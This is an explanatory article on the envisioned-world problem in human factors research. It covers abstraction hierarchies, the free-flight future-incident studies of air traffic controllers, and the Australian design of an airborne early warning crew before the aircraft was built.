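# The envisioned-world problem: describing technological systems that do not yet exist in order to anticipate their risks

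## What the envisioned-world problem is

The envisioned-world problem is the difficulty of studying, or designing for, a workplace that does not exist yet. It comes up whenever an organisation plans a technology big enough to change how people work, such as a new air traffic control system or a crewed mission to Mars, and wants to know in advance what could go wrong. In *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, Woods and Dekker (2000) ask how studies of today's work can inform a design that will change that work, the expertise it requires, and the ways it fails.

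A study of a new system that is already running can get the facts right, but it comes too late to change much. Dekker and Woods had made this point a year earlier, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, while working on future air traffic control. They argued that designers listen to findings early in a project and can do less and less with them as time goes on. By the time there is something to observe, the organisation has bought the hardware and written the procedures. An earlier study can have more influence, but it has to guess at the system. Miller and Feigh, in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, point to an automated air traffic control project that took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. They blame the lack of any adequate picture of the work it was meant to support, though that diagnosis is open to dispute because large software projects fail for many reasons.

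### Why a machine is not a substitute worker

The problem belongs to human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people, technology and organisations work together. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts helped to establish an early method in the field, which was to compare what people and machines each do better and assign tasks accordingly. Later researchers called the resulting lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts had three remedies for unreliable human work: training, design and automation. If these lists were a sound guide, anyone could describe a future job by taking today's and removing the tasks that the machine will do.

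A supermarket self-checkout shows why this fails. The machine, meant to replace a cashier, passes the scanning to untrained customers and leaves one employee watching six or eight tills at once. That employee approves the wine, clears the jammed receipt printer and has to judge from several metres away whether a shopper who didn't scan the cheese forgot or meant to skip it. Cashiers never had to make that judgement in that form, because they handled every item themselves. Nobody would have predicted the attendant's job by crossing "scan the goods" off the cashier's list of tasks.

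Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls the belief in clean replacement the Substitution Myth. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this belief is wrong because automation changes the nature of the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. In 1970s steelworks, for example, supervisors of newly automated plants could see little of the process. They did not know whether a manual correction would clash with one the controls were already making, so they often left faults to grow.

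Woods adds a second mechanism, which he calls the law of stretched systems, in which people use up any improvement by running the system harder. According to a review he quotes, much of the equipment in the 1991 Gulf War was designed to ease operators' burden, but commanders almost always used it to demand more of them. Operators' workarounds then hide the problems, so when something breaks, reviewers attribute it to human error. Woods doesn't count the changes that went to plan, so his evidence supports only the claim that this happens "often". In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth (2014) argue that automation has made safety-critical work more reliable and safer overall, but has also introduced a new class of failures. Prediction by crossing-out will miss these new failures.

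### Four difficulties with plans for future work

Woods and Dekker found four weaknesses in how people picture future work. Suppose a hospital pharmacy is about to buy a robot that stores medicines and picks them for each order.

People will have several different versions of the future in mind (*plurality*). The finance director pictures a pharmacy with fewer staff, while the chief pharmacist pictures the same staff spending their mornings on the wards. Each version will also be vague (*underspecification*). For example, nobody has written down who fetches an urgent drug at three in the morning when the robot has jammed with the hospital's only stock inside it. A version can also be *ungrounded*, which is Woods and Dekker's term for one that contradicts research findings. The managers expect staff who merely watch a machine to have less to do, but the studies that Dekker and Woods reviewed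 found that supervision often changes the demands on people without reducing them. Finally, advocates show *overconfidence* when they expect only the effects they have predicted. The business case includes a figure for picking errors avoided but doesn't account for new kinds of error.

These weaknesses make each other harder to correct. Evidence can't contradict a vague plan, and an advocate who never has to describe the night shift can stay confident about it. Woods advises treating every claim about future work as a hypothesis, but a hypothesis has to be definite before anyone can test it. This is why it helps to write out an envisioned world, a detailed description of the future system and the work people will do in it. Miller and Feigh observe that the four difficulties have no obvious remedy. They distinguish two ways to develop such a description, starting from the new technology or,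 as they prefer, starting from the work.

### The work domain and its levels

The description has to cover a whole sociotechnical system, not just a person and a screen. A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and machines whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, give hospitals, nuclear power plants, military aircraft and financial corporations as examples. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, counts everyone from legislators through managers to operators as part of the system that controls a hazard.

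Official documents are a poor guide to how such systems run, even when the systems already exist. Naikar and Elix describe a field study of navy aircraft carriers, where the formal organisation is a strict hierarchy but the crew abandon it during complex operations. Lower-ranked sailors with the right information take critical decisions without asking, and who does what changes with the circumstances. The researchers learned this by watching the crew on board, which is impossible when a ship or control room is still a proposal.

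The analyst therefore needs to describe something that stays the same when jobs, tools and habits change. The usual candidate is the work domain, which is the system that people are controlling, with its purposes and limits, described independently of any particular worker, task or tool. In the pharmacy, the work domain includes the medicines, the patients who need them, the drug laws and the budget, but not the pharmacist's morning routine. Cognitive work analysis, a family of methods first developed for nuclear power, describes the constraints on work, whereas a task analysis describes the best way of doing it. Its first phase, work domain analysis, produces an abstraction hierarchy, a five-level diagram that links a system's purposes, through its functions, to its physical parts.

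The table gives a small invented hierarchy for the pharmacy, before and after the robot.

| Level | The analyst's question | Pharmacy with shelves | Pharmacy with a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why does the pharmacy exist? | Patients get the medicines they need, within the law and the budget | The same |
| Values and priorities | How would anyone know that it is doing well? | Few wrong items, short waits on the wards, little expired stock | The same, at first |
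| Purpose-related functions | What must people or machines do, by whatever means? | Check prescriptions, store stock, pick and label, deliver, keep records | The same, plus keeping the robot and its stock database in order |
| Object-related processes | What can the equipment do, and where does it stop? | Open shelves keep packs in plain sight and within reach at any hour | The robot finds packs by barcode, one order at a time, behind a closed door |
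| Physical objects | What is in the room? | Shelves, fridge, label printer, trolley | Robot, fridge, label printer, trolley |

In a full diagram, lines join each entry to entries on the levels above and below. The linked entries above are the reasons for it, and those below are the means of achieving it, as *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* explains for a hospital ward. Baumgartner, Kunkes and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and Recommendations for Improving Medication Safety*, drew a hierarchy of how family doctors' offices manage medicines. In it, assessing the patient sits below one reason for doing it, the appropriate use of medications, and above two ways of doing it, chart review and diagnostic tests. The top level holds two purposes, the patient's well-being and the careful use of health care resources. These usually agree, but in extreme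 cases a clinician has to put one first.

The diagram's lines make it useful for finding risks. The open shelves are officially for storage, but a pharmacist who walks past them also notices that two drugs with similar names sit side by side, or that only one box of something is left. An accurate diagram therefore connects the shelves both to storing stock and to checking prescriptions. Once the robot replaces the shelves, the pharmacy still has to check prescriptions, but with one fewer aid. The hospital can learn this from the diagram before it buys anything, and can decide whether the robot's software should warn about similar names. *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service* describes this same use of the method, tracing how a new technology affects many parts of the work in a surgical setting.

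The example also shows why the upper levels survive a change of technology better than the lower ones do. Entries near the top state a purpose without specifying how to achieve it. "Deliver medicines to the wards" applies equally to a trolley, a pneumatic tube and a drone, while "shelves keep packs in plain sight" is no longer true once the shelves are removed. Miller and Feigh build on this by using the top three levels to connect present work to its future version. They expect that the constraints on present work will more often than not still apply.

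"More often than not" leaves room for exceptions, since a system's purpose and priorities can also change. A pharmacy with a fast robot may start to supply clinics across the city, and wards may complain about an hour's wait they once accepted. The law of stretched systems predicts such changes. *Envisaging the Future Air Traffic Management System* (2011) applied an abstraction hierarchy to air traffic plans for the following 15 years and analysed changes in purpose and priorities as well as in displays. The quality of a hierarchy also depends on the people who draw it. Baumgartner and colleagues began with a draft by a doctoral student in human factors and a resident physician, and a panel that included pharmacists, a family doctor and social scientists revised it until everyone agreed. The panel could check each line against offices its members knew. A panel on a future system can check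 only the upper levels this way, and perhaps not even those if nothing like the system exists today, as with dense drone traffic over a city.

### Consequences that nobody expected

An unanticipated consequence of a technology is an outcome that the people who introduced it did not expect. The idea goes back to the American sociologist Robert Merton's article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936). Merton warned against treating "unforeseen" as another word for "undesirable", since some surprises are welcome. He listed other causes besides ignorance. People assume that what worked before will work again, or want the intended result so much that they do not look for others, which is close to the overconfidence that Woods and Dekker describe. Making a prediction public can also change what people do, so that the prediction does not come true.

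The definition depends on whose expectations count. The night pharmacist may have expected the robot to jam since the first sales meeting, but the jam would still be unanticipated if nobody who chose the robot had asked. Anticipating risks therefore partly means finding people who know the job and giving them something definite to react to. Dekker and Woods did this by giving working controllers, pilots and dispatchers invented "future incidents", near misses or failures that could happen if one version of the plan came about. They held that such a study is valid to the extent that it poses the problems the future system would pose and its participants have real expertise, and they considered a realistic-looking simulator less important.

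Neither condition includes a date. Describing a future system and forecasting when it will arrive are separate tasks, and people judge them by different evidence. A description is conditional: if the pharmacy works this way, these people will face these problems. It can be useful even if the robot comes five years late, or never comes in that form because the description led the hospital to buy something else. A forecast that the robot will be running by March is wrong if it isn't running by then, even if the forecaster understood pharmacies well.

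The distinction matters most for systems whose arrival is in dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Definitions differ over how wide the range must be and which humans set the level, so two people can give different dates for AGI while expecting the same machines. An analyst can set those dates aside and ask what would happen if such a system ran a city's roads, who could overrule it and what information they would have. The date matters again when someone has to decide how soon to act on the answers, because the design becomes harder to change as the system's arrival gets closer.

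## Free flight: a future air traffic system examined in the 1990s

Free flight was a proposal from the mid-1990s to let aircraft in the United States choose their own course, altitude and speed, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when necessary. RTCA, an organisation that advised the American government on aviation technology, published a set of rules for it in 1995. NASA funded research on how the change would affect controllers' work. Nobody had run busy airspace this way, so the researchers could read the plans but could not observe a control room that used them.

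### What would change for controllers

Airliners mostly follow airways, fixed routes that link points on a map. A controller manages a block of airspace called a sector and tells each aircraft in it where to fly. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who led a National Research Council study of air traffic control, described the American system as incredibly safe in a paper for *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), edited by Scerbo and Mouloua. The system handled about 60 million take-offs and landings a year. But he reported forecasts that traffic would outgrow it over the following 20 years, and every extra aircraft takes up some of a controller's attention.

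Free flight would avoid this limit by spreading aircraft across the sky and giving part of the controller's job to pilots. Each aircraft would determine its precise position by satellite navigation and broadcast it to others nearby. With an electronic alert zone around their aircraft, crews could keep clear of most traffic themselves. Controllers would take over if a manoeuvre might interfere with another aircraft, traffic became too dense for free routing, or safety required restrictions. Advocates expected the airspace to hold more traffic and controllers to have less routine work.

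This is a form of management by exception, in which a supervisor leaves routine matters alone and deals only with unusual ones. The idea comes from factories and offices. In 1911 the American engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to read only short summaries in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results. In free flight, software would do the assistant's job.

Dekker and Woods objected that nobody had properly worked out what an exception was. They use *anomaly* for something unexpected in the process itself, such as two aircraft on converging courses, and *exception* for a judgement that the people dealing with the anomaly are not coping, or soon won't be. Software can measure the distance between two aircraft much more easily than it can determine whether the crews have seen each other and agreed who will turn. The 1995 rules relied mainly on measurable triggers,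 such as miles of separation and traffic density, plus a vague clause about other conditions that compromise safety.

### The future incident technique

Philip Smith, Woods and colleagues developed a way to examine such a plan with very little equipment. *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues, 1996), a report to NASA, describes the method. Over several studies, the researchers worked with 40 controllers, pilots, traffic managers and dispatchers. An airline's dispatchers plan its flights and share responsibility for their safety with the crew.

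The team started with the present system and the ways it already fails. They studied the National Route Program, under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs American air traffic control, had begun to let airlines file routes of their own choosing. They also used earlier research on how people and automation fail together, as when the steelworks supervisors let faults grow. A controller who has stopped directing aircraft might end up in the same position.

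The next step is to write the future incident. Its trigger should be an event that could occur with any generation of equipment, because nobody can be sure which equipment the future system will have. Dekker and Woods used thunderstorms, clear air turbulence, a loss of cabin pressure and a radio failure. They chose the weak points with the help of controllers, pilots, dispatchers and airline safety officers from several countries, and kept those helpers out of the later sessions so that no participant would know the incidents in advance.

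Practitioners then work through the incident, and the team tried three ways of doing this. In interviews, the team asked experts how likely the events were and how they would prevent or recover from them. In other sessions, the team handed out a mock investigation report, written as though the incident had already happened, and asked the group how people could have avoided it. In role-playing sessions, participants received the opening situation and the new rules, moved aircraft around a gaming board and argued about what to do next.

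None of this needed working software. If participants wanted a display that didn't exist, the researchers asked them what it would have to show. Smith and colleagues accepted the loss of realism because realistic simulators are expensive and usually become available late in a project.

### A radio failure under the new rules

For the radio-failure study, Dekker and Woods invited four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, a dispatcher with 10 years and a pilot with 32. Before the session, the participants studied the new rules in the form they normally receive them, using air traffic control handbook pages and official circulars that the researchers had faked. In the laboratory, they sat in front of maps of the future airspace and a still picture of a future radar screen. A researcher briefed them on the situation as a controller going off duty briefs the next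 one.

Two streams of traffic cross. One aircraft reports that it is starting to climb, and then its radio and the equipment that reports its altitude both fail. Its transponder, the device that answers radar signals, shows 7600, the code for lost communications. Its collision-avoidance equipment may have failed as well. A rush-hour wave of other aircraft is approaching, and no controller is directing any of them.

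The group first tried to establish where the silent aircraft was. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but it had been about to climb, and one participant pointed out that it might already be at 37,000. They also disagreed about where it was going. The flight plan showed it heading for its home base, where the airline had its maintenance workshops. One controller expected it to divert to the nearest suitable airport. Another expected it to fly to the point where its approach began and circle there until its estimated time of arrival. The pilot doubted that most crews would carry on to home base. Written procedures for radio failure already existed, but Dekker and Woods observe that a procedure only indicates what a crew might do.

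Somebody then suggested calling the airline, since its dispatchers might receive engine power readings that would show whether the aircraft was climbing. Others objected that this would take too much coordination. Dekker and Woods saw a wider danger that, in a future incident, different people might together hold all the facts needed to solve a problem, but nobody would be able to combine them in time.

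When a radio fails in the existing system, controllers also have to guess where one aircraft will go, but they have directed all the others. Under free flight, they might have to guess about the others too. The controllers considered the possible responses, starting with the most forceful.

| Proposed response | What it would achieve | Objections in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Take direct control of every incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | No aircraft moves without an instruction | One controller would suddenly be directing a whole wave of traffic, and five miles might be twice the spacing needed |
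| Leave the crews free to manoeuvre, but have them announce each move first | The controller knows what everyone intends | A controller busy with an emergency can't listen to a stream of announcements |
| Take control of only the aircraft at the front of the wave | The effort goes where the danger is greatest | Nobody knows what the aircraft behind will do, and the mixture could bring aircraft together |
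| Warn the incoming crews about the silent aircraft | Crews can look out for themselves | The warning can't include where the aircraft is going |

They agreed on none of these. One controller eventually asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming crews would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays. That would have left the controllers, whose job was to handle exceptions, with no role in this one. The idea was also doubtful, because those displays depend on the altitude that other aircraft report, and the silent aircraft had stopped reporting its own.

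### Too early or too late

According to Dekker and Woods, a controller in this position decides when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much freedom to take away from them. The first decision largely determines the other two.

Suppose that twelve aircraft are approaching and the silent aircraft will reach their path in ten minutes. If the controller acts now, any of the twelve could turn out to be in danger, so the restrictions have to cover all of them. This creates a sudden burst of work and delays flights. Ten or eleven crews will have lost their freedom for no reason that they can see, and if nothing happens, they may conclude that the controller overreacted. A controller who does this at every sign of trouble brings back the old system and eliminates the extra capacity that justified free flight.

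If the controller waits eight minutes, it may be clear that only two aircraft are at risk. But that leaves only two minutes to understand the situation, take over both aircraft and give them exact instructions, while the other ten keep choosing their own courses around them. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind, because waiting makes the decision better informed but harder to carry out.

The paper argues that an alarm telling the controller when to step in only moves the decision into a machine, because somebody still has to choose the setting. An early alarm will flag conflicts that an experienced controller would have known to ignore, while a late one will leave the controller taking over in the middle of an emergency. Either way, the job passes abruptly from fully automatic to fully manual. The paper favors software that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things steady,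 so that a supervisor can look into a difficulty before it becomes a crisis. In another session, the participants also found that it took less work to tell all aircraft to stay out of one area than to tell each where to go.

Dekker and Woods doubt that controllers can learn the right moment to intervene through practice, partly because when a controller acts early, for example by separating two aircraft ten minutes ahead, nobody finds out whether the crews would have managed by themselves. Controllers may therefore come to think they are intervening too often and wait longer, until a close call makes them act early again. The researchers based this cycle on conversations with practitioners and did not observe it over time. Their stronger claim, that no amount of training can remove the dilemma, also rests on argument rather than measurement. Practice could make late interventions faster or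 teach controllers which warning signs to trust, and a session lasting a few days can't show how much it would help.

Rules about blame could matter as much as skill. One controller told Smith and colleagues that if controllers were held responsible whenever two free-flying aircraft came too close, they would take control early instead of waiting for the crews to sort things out. Such a rule could undo much of the plan, even if all the technology worked.

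### What practitioners' judgements are worth

Dekker and Woods also wrote a chapter in 1999 on the wider problem of getting data about systems that don't exist. Their 2002 paper with Mooij returned to this problem and set out the four difficulties with plans for future work. A written incident helps with at least one of these, underspecification, because people who have to decide what to do about a particular aircraft soon find gaps in the rules.

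The radio-failure session is good evidence of that kind. Six experienced people had the proposed rules in front of them and no deadline, yet they couldn't agree on a response. One such case is enough to show that the rules have a gap. The sessions also revealed what information people would miss. A controller told Smith and colleagues that traffic on fixed routes crosses at known places, so controllers learn which points to watch. With free routing, he said, "everything is a focus point". A designer who had never worked as a controller could easily overlook this.

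The sessions can't show how often such trouble would occur. Smith and colleagues chose the situations that would test a future system hardest, so difficult sessions don't mean that free flight would usually be difficult. Dekker and Woods also didn't run the same radio failure under the existing rules, where it might have caused a good deal of argument too.

The lack of time pressure is a more awkward limitation, because the main finding is that late intervention leaves too little time. The radar picture was static, and the participants could talk for as long as they liked. Dekker and Woods had a good reason for this, since they wanted the group to explore as many possibilities as it could, but they therefore established why time would be short without measuring how short. Measuring it would require a simulated workplace in which events keep moving, like the one a later team built for spacewalks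 on Mars.

The participants' expertise also came from the old system. Controllers who have directed every aircraft for 14 years may find it unnatural to stop, and may see danger in an arrangement that a new recruit would accept. But the link between when and how to intervene appeared again in the sessions on turbulence, storms and cabin pressure, so it isn't peculiar to radio failure. After studying how controllers work for three years, the National Research Council panel under Wickens had a related concern about moving strategic control to the cockpit, where workload was already a problem, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics The Fallacies of Free Flight* (2000). The panel preferred to give controllers more automation, according to the University of Illinois announcement *Panel Recommends Types Of Automation For Air-Traffic Control* (1998).

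### What became of free flight

By 1999 the American proposal had partly turned into another programme, Safe Flight 21. Airliners in busy American and European airspace still depend on controllers to keep them apart, so the conditions under which Dekker and Woods predicted a double bind have not come about, and nobody has tested their prediction in that setting. There is no good evidence on whether warnings like theirs helped to stop the plan or whether cost and technical difficulty would have stopped it anyway.

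Some of the other difficulties can be checked, because the FAA did adopt management by exception, though only for planning routes before take-off. Airlines soon filed routes that cut across the arrival and departure lanes of large airports. Flights from southern Florida to Minneapolis, for example, began to cross the departure lanes of Chicago O'Hare. Controllers could not handle the crossing traffic, so they refused the route or rerouted flights in the air, which used extra time and fuel. The FAA created new high-altitude sectors for east-west flights over Chicago. Those flights then saved fuel, but flights using Chicago's airports had to stay lower than they wanted and burned more. Aviation Today describes a similar trade-off, in which letting three or four aircraft cross could slow departures by 20%.

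The 1996 report warned that whoever gains the authority to choose routes also needs the information to choose well. One airline employee compared planning under the new programme to "shooting ducks in the dark", because the airlines could not see where traffic was building up. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999) found in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* that the airlines had gained significantly from the programme, though less than they could have. Under an earlier version, airlines had to ask permission for their preferred routes, and their dispatchers learned from the resulting conversations where the bottlenecks were. When the airlines no longer had to ask, dispatchers lost many of these opportunities to learn.

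This supports the warning about information, with two reservations. Much the same team made both the prediction and the assessment, and the programme was already running when they made the prediction, so they were partly extending a trend they could see. The case also concerns plans made on the ground, where a bad decision usually wastes fuel, so it is weak evidence about a controller with two minutes left to act. Smith and colleagues recommended tools to share what each side knew, rather than a return to the permission system. They also recommended a neutral referee for cases in which airlines compete for the same landing slots. The referee would limit the number of arrivals, and each airline would choose which of its own flights to land.

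NASA's Ames and Langley research centres later ran a joint simulation of the mix of free and directed aircraft that the participants had disliked. Lee, Prevot and colleagues describe it in *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace*. Both pilots and controllers had advanced decision aids and a data link, so the simulation covered a better-equipped future than the radio-failure session had.

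Larger programmes followed, NextGen in the United States and SESAR in Europe. *Will Cost-Effectiveness Decisions Determine Future 4D Air Traffic Management Concepts* (2015) records that both changed markedly over their first decade, took longer than planned and drew sharp criticism from airlines and officials. It attributes the changes and delays mainly to the difficulty of a task that involves large investments, many decision-makers and very little tolerance for accidents. Europe has meanwhile expanded free route airspace, where airlines can plan their own paths across large areas while controllers remain responsible for separation. This keeps the more popular part of free flight, the choice of route, without the transfer of responsibility for separation that would have created the double bind.

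The question of when to take over still arises in adaptive automation, in which software steps in to help an overloaded person. Dekker and Woods described this approach as a mirror image of management by exception. Researchers have since tried to build such systems for air traffic controllers. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* lists the problems that make them hard to design: what should count as a time of need, when the software should intervene, and when it should give control back.

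## The crew of a surveillance aircraft that had not been built

A group of Australian defence researchers set out to design the crew of an aircraft that existed only as a concept. They had less to work with than the free-flight researchers, who had a set of proposed rules to examine. Australia was planning to buy an Airborne Early Warning and Control aircraft, which carries a powerful radar and a cabin team that tracks activity in an area and coordinates friendly forces there. The project office wanted to know how many people the cabin needed and how they should share the work, but there was no aircraft, mock-up or simulator in which to try anything out.

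Neelam Naikar, Brett Pearce, Dominic Drumm and Penelope Sanderson described their solution in a paper for the *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (2002) and a journal article, *Designing Teams for First-of-a-Kind, Complex Systems* (2003). They finished the team design before Australia signed a contract with Boeing in December 2000, while changes to the aircraft were still cheap.

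### Work that nobody could watch

A first-of-a-kind system has no close existing equivalent. In *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems*, Roth and Mumaw (1995) developed a method for such cases while designing control displays for advanced process plants. They could not study expert operators because nobody had run one of these plants yet.

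Team designers normally start by analysing the work, either by watching people do it or by listing the tasks and procedures they should follow. Nobody is yet operating a first-of-a-kind system, so analysts could only watch crews on an older aircraft. Naikar, Pearce and colleagues warned that analysts who did this might copy unproductive habits into the new design and miss better ways of working that the new equipment allows. If analysts list the tasks instead, they must do so while much of the equipment is still undecided, and workers will depart from the list as they gain experience or meet something unexpected.

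Task analysis has some of these problems even in workplaces that already exist. In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a report for the American nuclear regulator, Roth, O'Hara and colleagues point out that when people supervise automation, their monitoring and decisions are harder to observe than manual work at a control panel. They add that the traditional methods suit planned activities with known steps, but unplanned events can pose the greatest risk.

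The Australian aircraft was only partly the first of its kind, since the United States Air Force's AWACS and the United States Navy's E-2C already did a similar job. Naikar and her colleagues called it that because its technology was far more advanced, so its crew might work quite differently. The researchers could still learn from the older aircraft what such a crew was for, and they drew on people who knew those aircraft.

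### A model of the job, and a use for it in judging bids

The researchers used cognitive work analysis because it lets an analyst describe the constraints on work when there are no workers to observe. They built an abstraction hierarchy from defence documents and from interviews and discussions with military experts, scientists, operations analysts and engineers. The top level was the aircraft's purpose, early warning and control of events in its assigned area. One of the priorities below it was to keep a "knowledge edge", which meant knowing more about the situation than the opponent. The functions included representing the tactical situation. The lowest levels covered sensing and exchanging information, and the equipment for doing so, such as radar and radio.

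A model like this can also help a buyer compare bids. *Work Domain Analysis* (2005), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, records that Naikar and Sanderson (2001) used work domain analysis to evaluate competing design proposals for the same aircraft. Suppose one bidder offers a longer-range radar and another offers more radio channels. A list of specifications can't show which matters more, but an evaluator can use the hierarchy to trace each feature upwards and ask how much it would improve the crew's picture of events, and whether that improvement would help the aircraft fulfil its purpose. The evaluator still has to judge how much each improvement is worth. Since Australia bought only one of the designs, nobody can check how the others would have performed.

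The hierarchy does not show what the crew will be doing at any particular time, so the researchers charted ten *work problems* against the phases of a mission, such as flying to the assigned area, working there and returning to base. A work problem is something that somebody on board has to deal with, regardless of who does it or how. One was developing the air and surface picture, a current account of the aircraft and ships in the area. Another was managing the crew, which they defined as distributing tasks and resources among its members as conditions change. A work problem can run through several phases.

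A work problem is less specific than a task. "Develop the picture", for example, leaves open which buttons to press and whether one person does the work or four share it. The researchers could therefore give the same ten problems to crews of different sizes and see how each coped.

### Walking a crew through a battle

The project office had four main questions about the crew. The table shows the options the researchers considered plausible, and the combinations in four of the crews they examined.

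| Question | Plausible options | The four crews |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Six to ten | Six or ten |
| How many levels of hierarchy? | Two or three | Two |
| Should the crew split into subteams? | Yes or no | No |
| What should each person be able to do? | One dedicated role, or several roles | Both options, at each size |

The full set of options allows 40 combinations, so comparing a few contrasting crews was much more practical than trying them all.

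The researchers then wrote air defence scenarios with the help of Australian military personnel. Some were routine, such as general surveillance of northern Australia, and others were exceptional, such as supporting allied forces in battle. They tried the four crews on an eight-hour mission with 48 major friendly assets to look after and much hostile activity. They divided each scenario into episodes, such as strike aircraft entering a no-fly zone or an enemy firing on friendly ships.

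For every episode, the researchers asked military experts what each member of a given crew would be doing, and recorded the answers on a whiteboard. When work moved between crew members, they noted who had to talk to whom and why the new person got the work. When assigning work, the experts might consider who was busy, who needed the information anyway, or what the mission would demand next.

In one episode, a single request for help involves all six members of the crew. The specialist in electronic support, which means detecting and analysing signals such as other forces' radar, has too much to do and tells the mission commander, who asks a fighter controller to help. The specialist and the controller agree on how to divide the signals between them. The controller was also working on the air and surface picture, so the commander asks a second controller to take over that work, and the first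 has to brief the second on what is unfinished. The commander then tells the two other people working on the picture about the change.

The researchers turned the whiteboard records into charts and counted how many people were working on each problem, how many problems and aircraft each person had, and how often people handed work to one another. Among the crews whose members could do several jobs, ten-person crews handed off work less often than six-person crews.

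A less obvious difference between the two six-person crews was in who maintained the air and surface picture. In the crew with dedicated roles, at least one person worked only on the picture throughout the mission. In the multiskilled crew, the people responsible for it were also controlling aircraft at critical moments. The researchers traced this difference up the hierarchy and concluded, without specifying any displays or controls, that the multiskilled crew might struggle to represent the tactical situation and to keep its knowledge edge.

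Such a walkthrough is good at showing that somebody has been given three jobs at once. It is weaker evidence about whether that person would fail, because the experts have to estimate how demanding the jobs are and may have underestimated how much the new equipment would help. Comparing the two crews is more reliable than predicting how either would perform, because such errors would often affect both, though not always equally.

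### The crew that the project adopted

The researchers used these results to write requirements for the crew and then designed a crew to meet them. The design left the number of people and the chain of command open. In *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011), Naikar gives one version with seven positions. The mission commander has one role, and each of the other six positions combines at least two roles, such as electronic support and general surveillance.

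One crew position is flexible. If administrative duties are distracting the mission commander, the person in this position acts as deputy and takes over those duties. Otherwise, the same person can control fighters, help with surveillance or relieve colleagues so that they can rest. The crew thus gains or loses a level of hierarchy during the mission.

Military experts, including some with experience of AWACS and the E-2C, judged this design better than the ones they had produced themselves. The project office adopted it and changed the aircraft's technical specification to suit the crew. The change cost the government nothing because nobody had signed the contract yet. The researchers had observed that in many military purchases the equipment comes first and the crew has to fit around it.

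Bisantz, Roth and colleagues (2003) also tried this, in *Integrating cognitive analyses in a large scale system design*. They used abstraction hierarchies and models of decision-making to plan a warship's combat command centre. Their results fed into recommendations on automation, people's roles and early versions of the displays.

### Did the crew design work?

A common weakness of such projects is that they stop at a design on paper. The Australian design went further than most because it changed a real purchase, but the only evidence for it came from work at a whiteboard. The 2002 paper acknowledged that this way of designing teams had no empirical support, and Naikar repeated the point in 2011.

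She gave several reasons. When the researchers did the work, they had nothing to test the crew in. Once the aircraft existed, a crew might do well because the displays were good enough for any sensible team to succeed. To show that the method was better than others, someone would also have to design crews by those other methods and test them all, and the project had neither the time nor the money. The Defence Department instead took steps to manage the risk that the design was unsuitable.

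The problem with the displays is less serious than it sounds, because researchers could give differently organised crews the same missions in the same simulator. Better displays could not then explain any difference between the crews. The test would still not be entirely fair, since the project had adjusted the aircraft to suit the design it adopted. A more convincing obstacle is that each trial would occupy a whole trained crew for hours.

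Without such a trial, Naikar judged the work's usefulness by asking whether it had influenced the project and contributed something that standard methods could not. It did well on both counts, but neither shows that the crew would perform well. A persuasive bad design could also influence a project. The experts' approval is somewhat better evidence, because they knew the job and had their own designs to compare it with. But they were still judging a plan, and the researchers themselves reported the verdict.

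The 2002 paper also defended the method on the grounds that many new systems will go ahead without experimental data whatever researchers do. A project has to choose some crew, and comparing the options systematically is likely to work better than following habit or delaying the choice until the equipment is finished. This is a good reason to use the method when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show how much better the resulting crews are.

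Experiments on related uses of cognitive work analysis have had mixed results. The most favourable results are for ecological interfaces, displays designed to show operators how a system's equipment serves its functions and purposes. According to Naikar's review, people generally handled complex or unusual tasks better with these displays than with existing ones, and did no worse on simple tasks. This supports the idea of modelling a work domain, but designing a display is very different from designing a crew.

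Crone's *Selecting Measures to Evaluate Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, which came from Naikar's own organisation, reports a less favourable result. It compares two methods of choosing what to measure when evaluating aircrews, one based on constraints and the other on tasks. Crews flew tactical missions in an advanced simulator, with or without a change to one of the aircraft's systems. Two experiments found no significant difference in how sensitive or suitable the resulting measures were. Crone was not testing the crew design, and he had a working simulator, so there were tasks to analyse. But his result suggests that the advantage of describing constraints may be small once a system exists.

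The aircraft, now called the E-7A Wedgetail, has since entered service. No known published study compares the crew design with how crews work on board, or with another way of organising them.

### Designing for adaptation

Naikar and her colleagues later considered another limitation of the project. They had tested their crews on scenarios they could think of, but the most dangerous events are often ones nobody has thought of. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) raises the same objection to the future incidents that Woods and Dekker used. However many credible incidents researchers write, workers will eventually face a different one. The article recommends basing designs on the boundaries of successful work and leaving people free to act as they see fit within those boundaries.

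This approach is called designing for adaptation. The designer plans for several ways of sharing the work instead of looking for the single best crew. Naikar's 2011 version starts from the considerations that could decide who does what, such as who has the skills, who can get the information, how to spread the workload, how to limit the need for coordination, and what safety and the regulations require. The designer applies these separately and together to produce a set of possible arrangements, works out what each would need, and creates a team that can switch between them.

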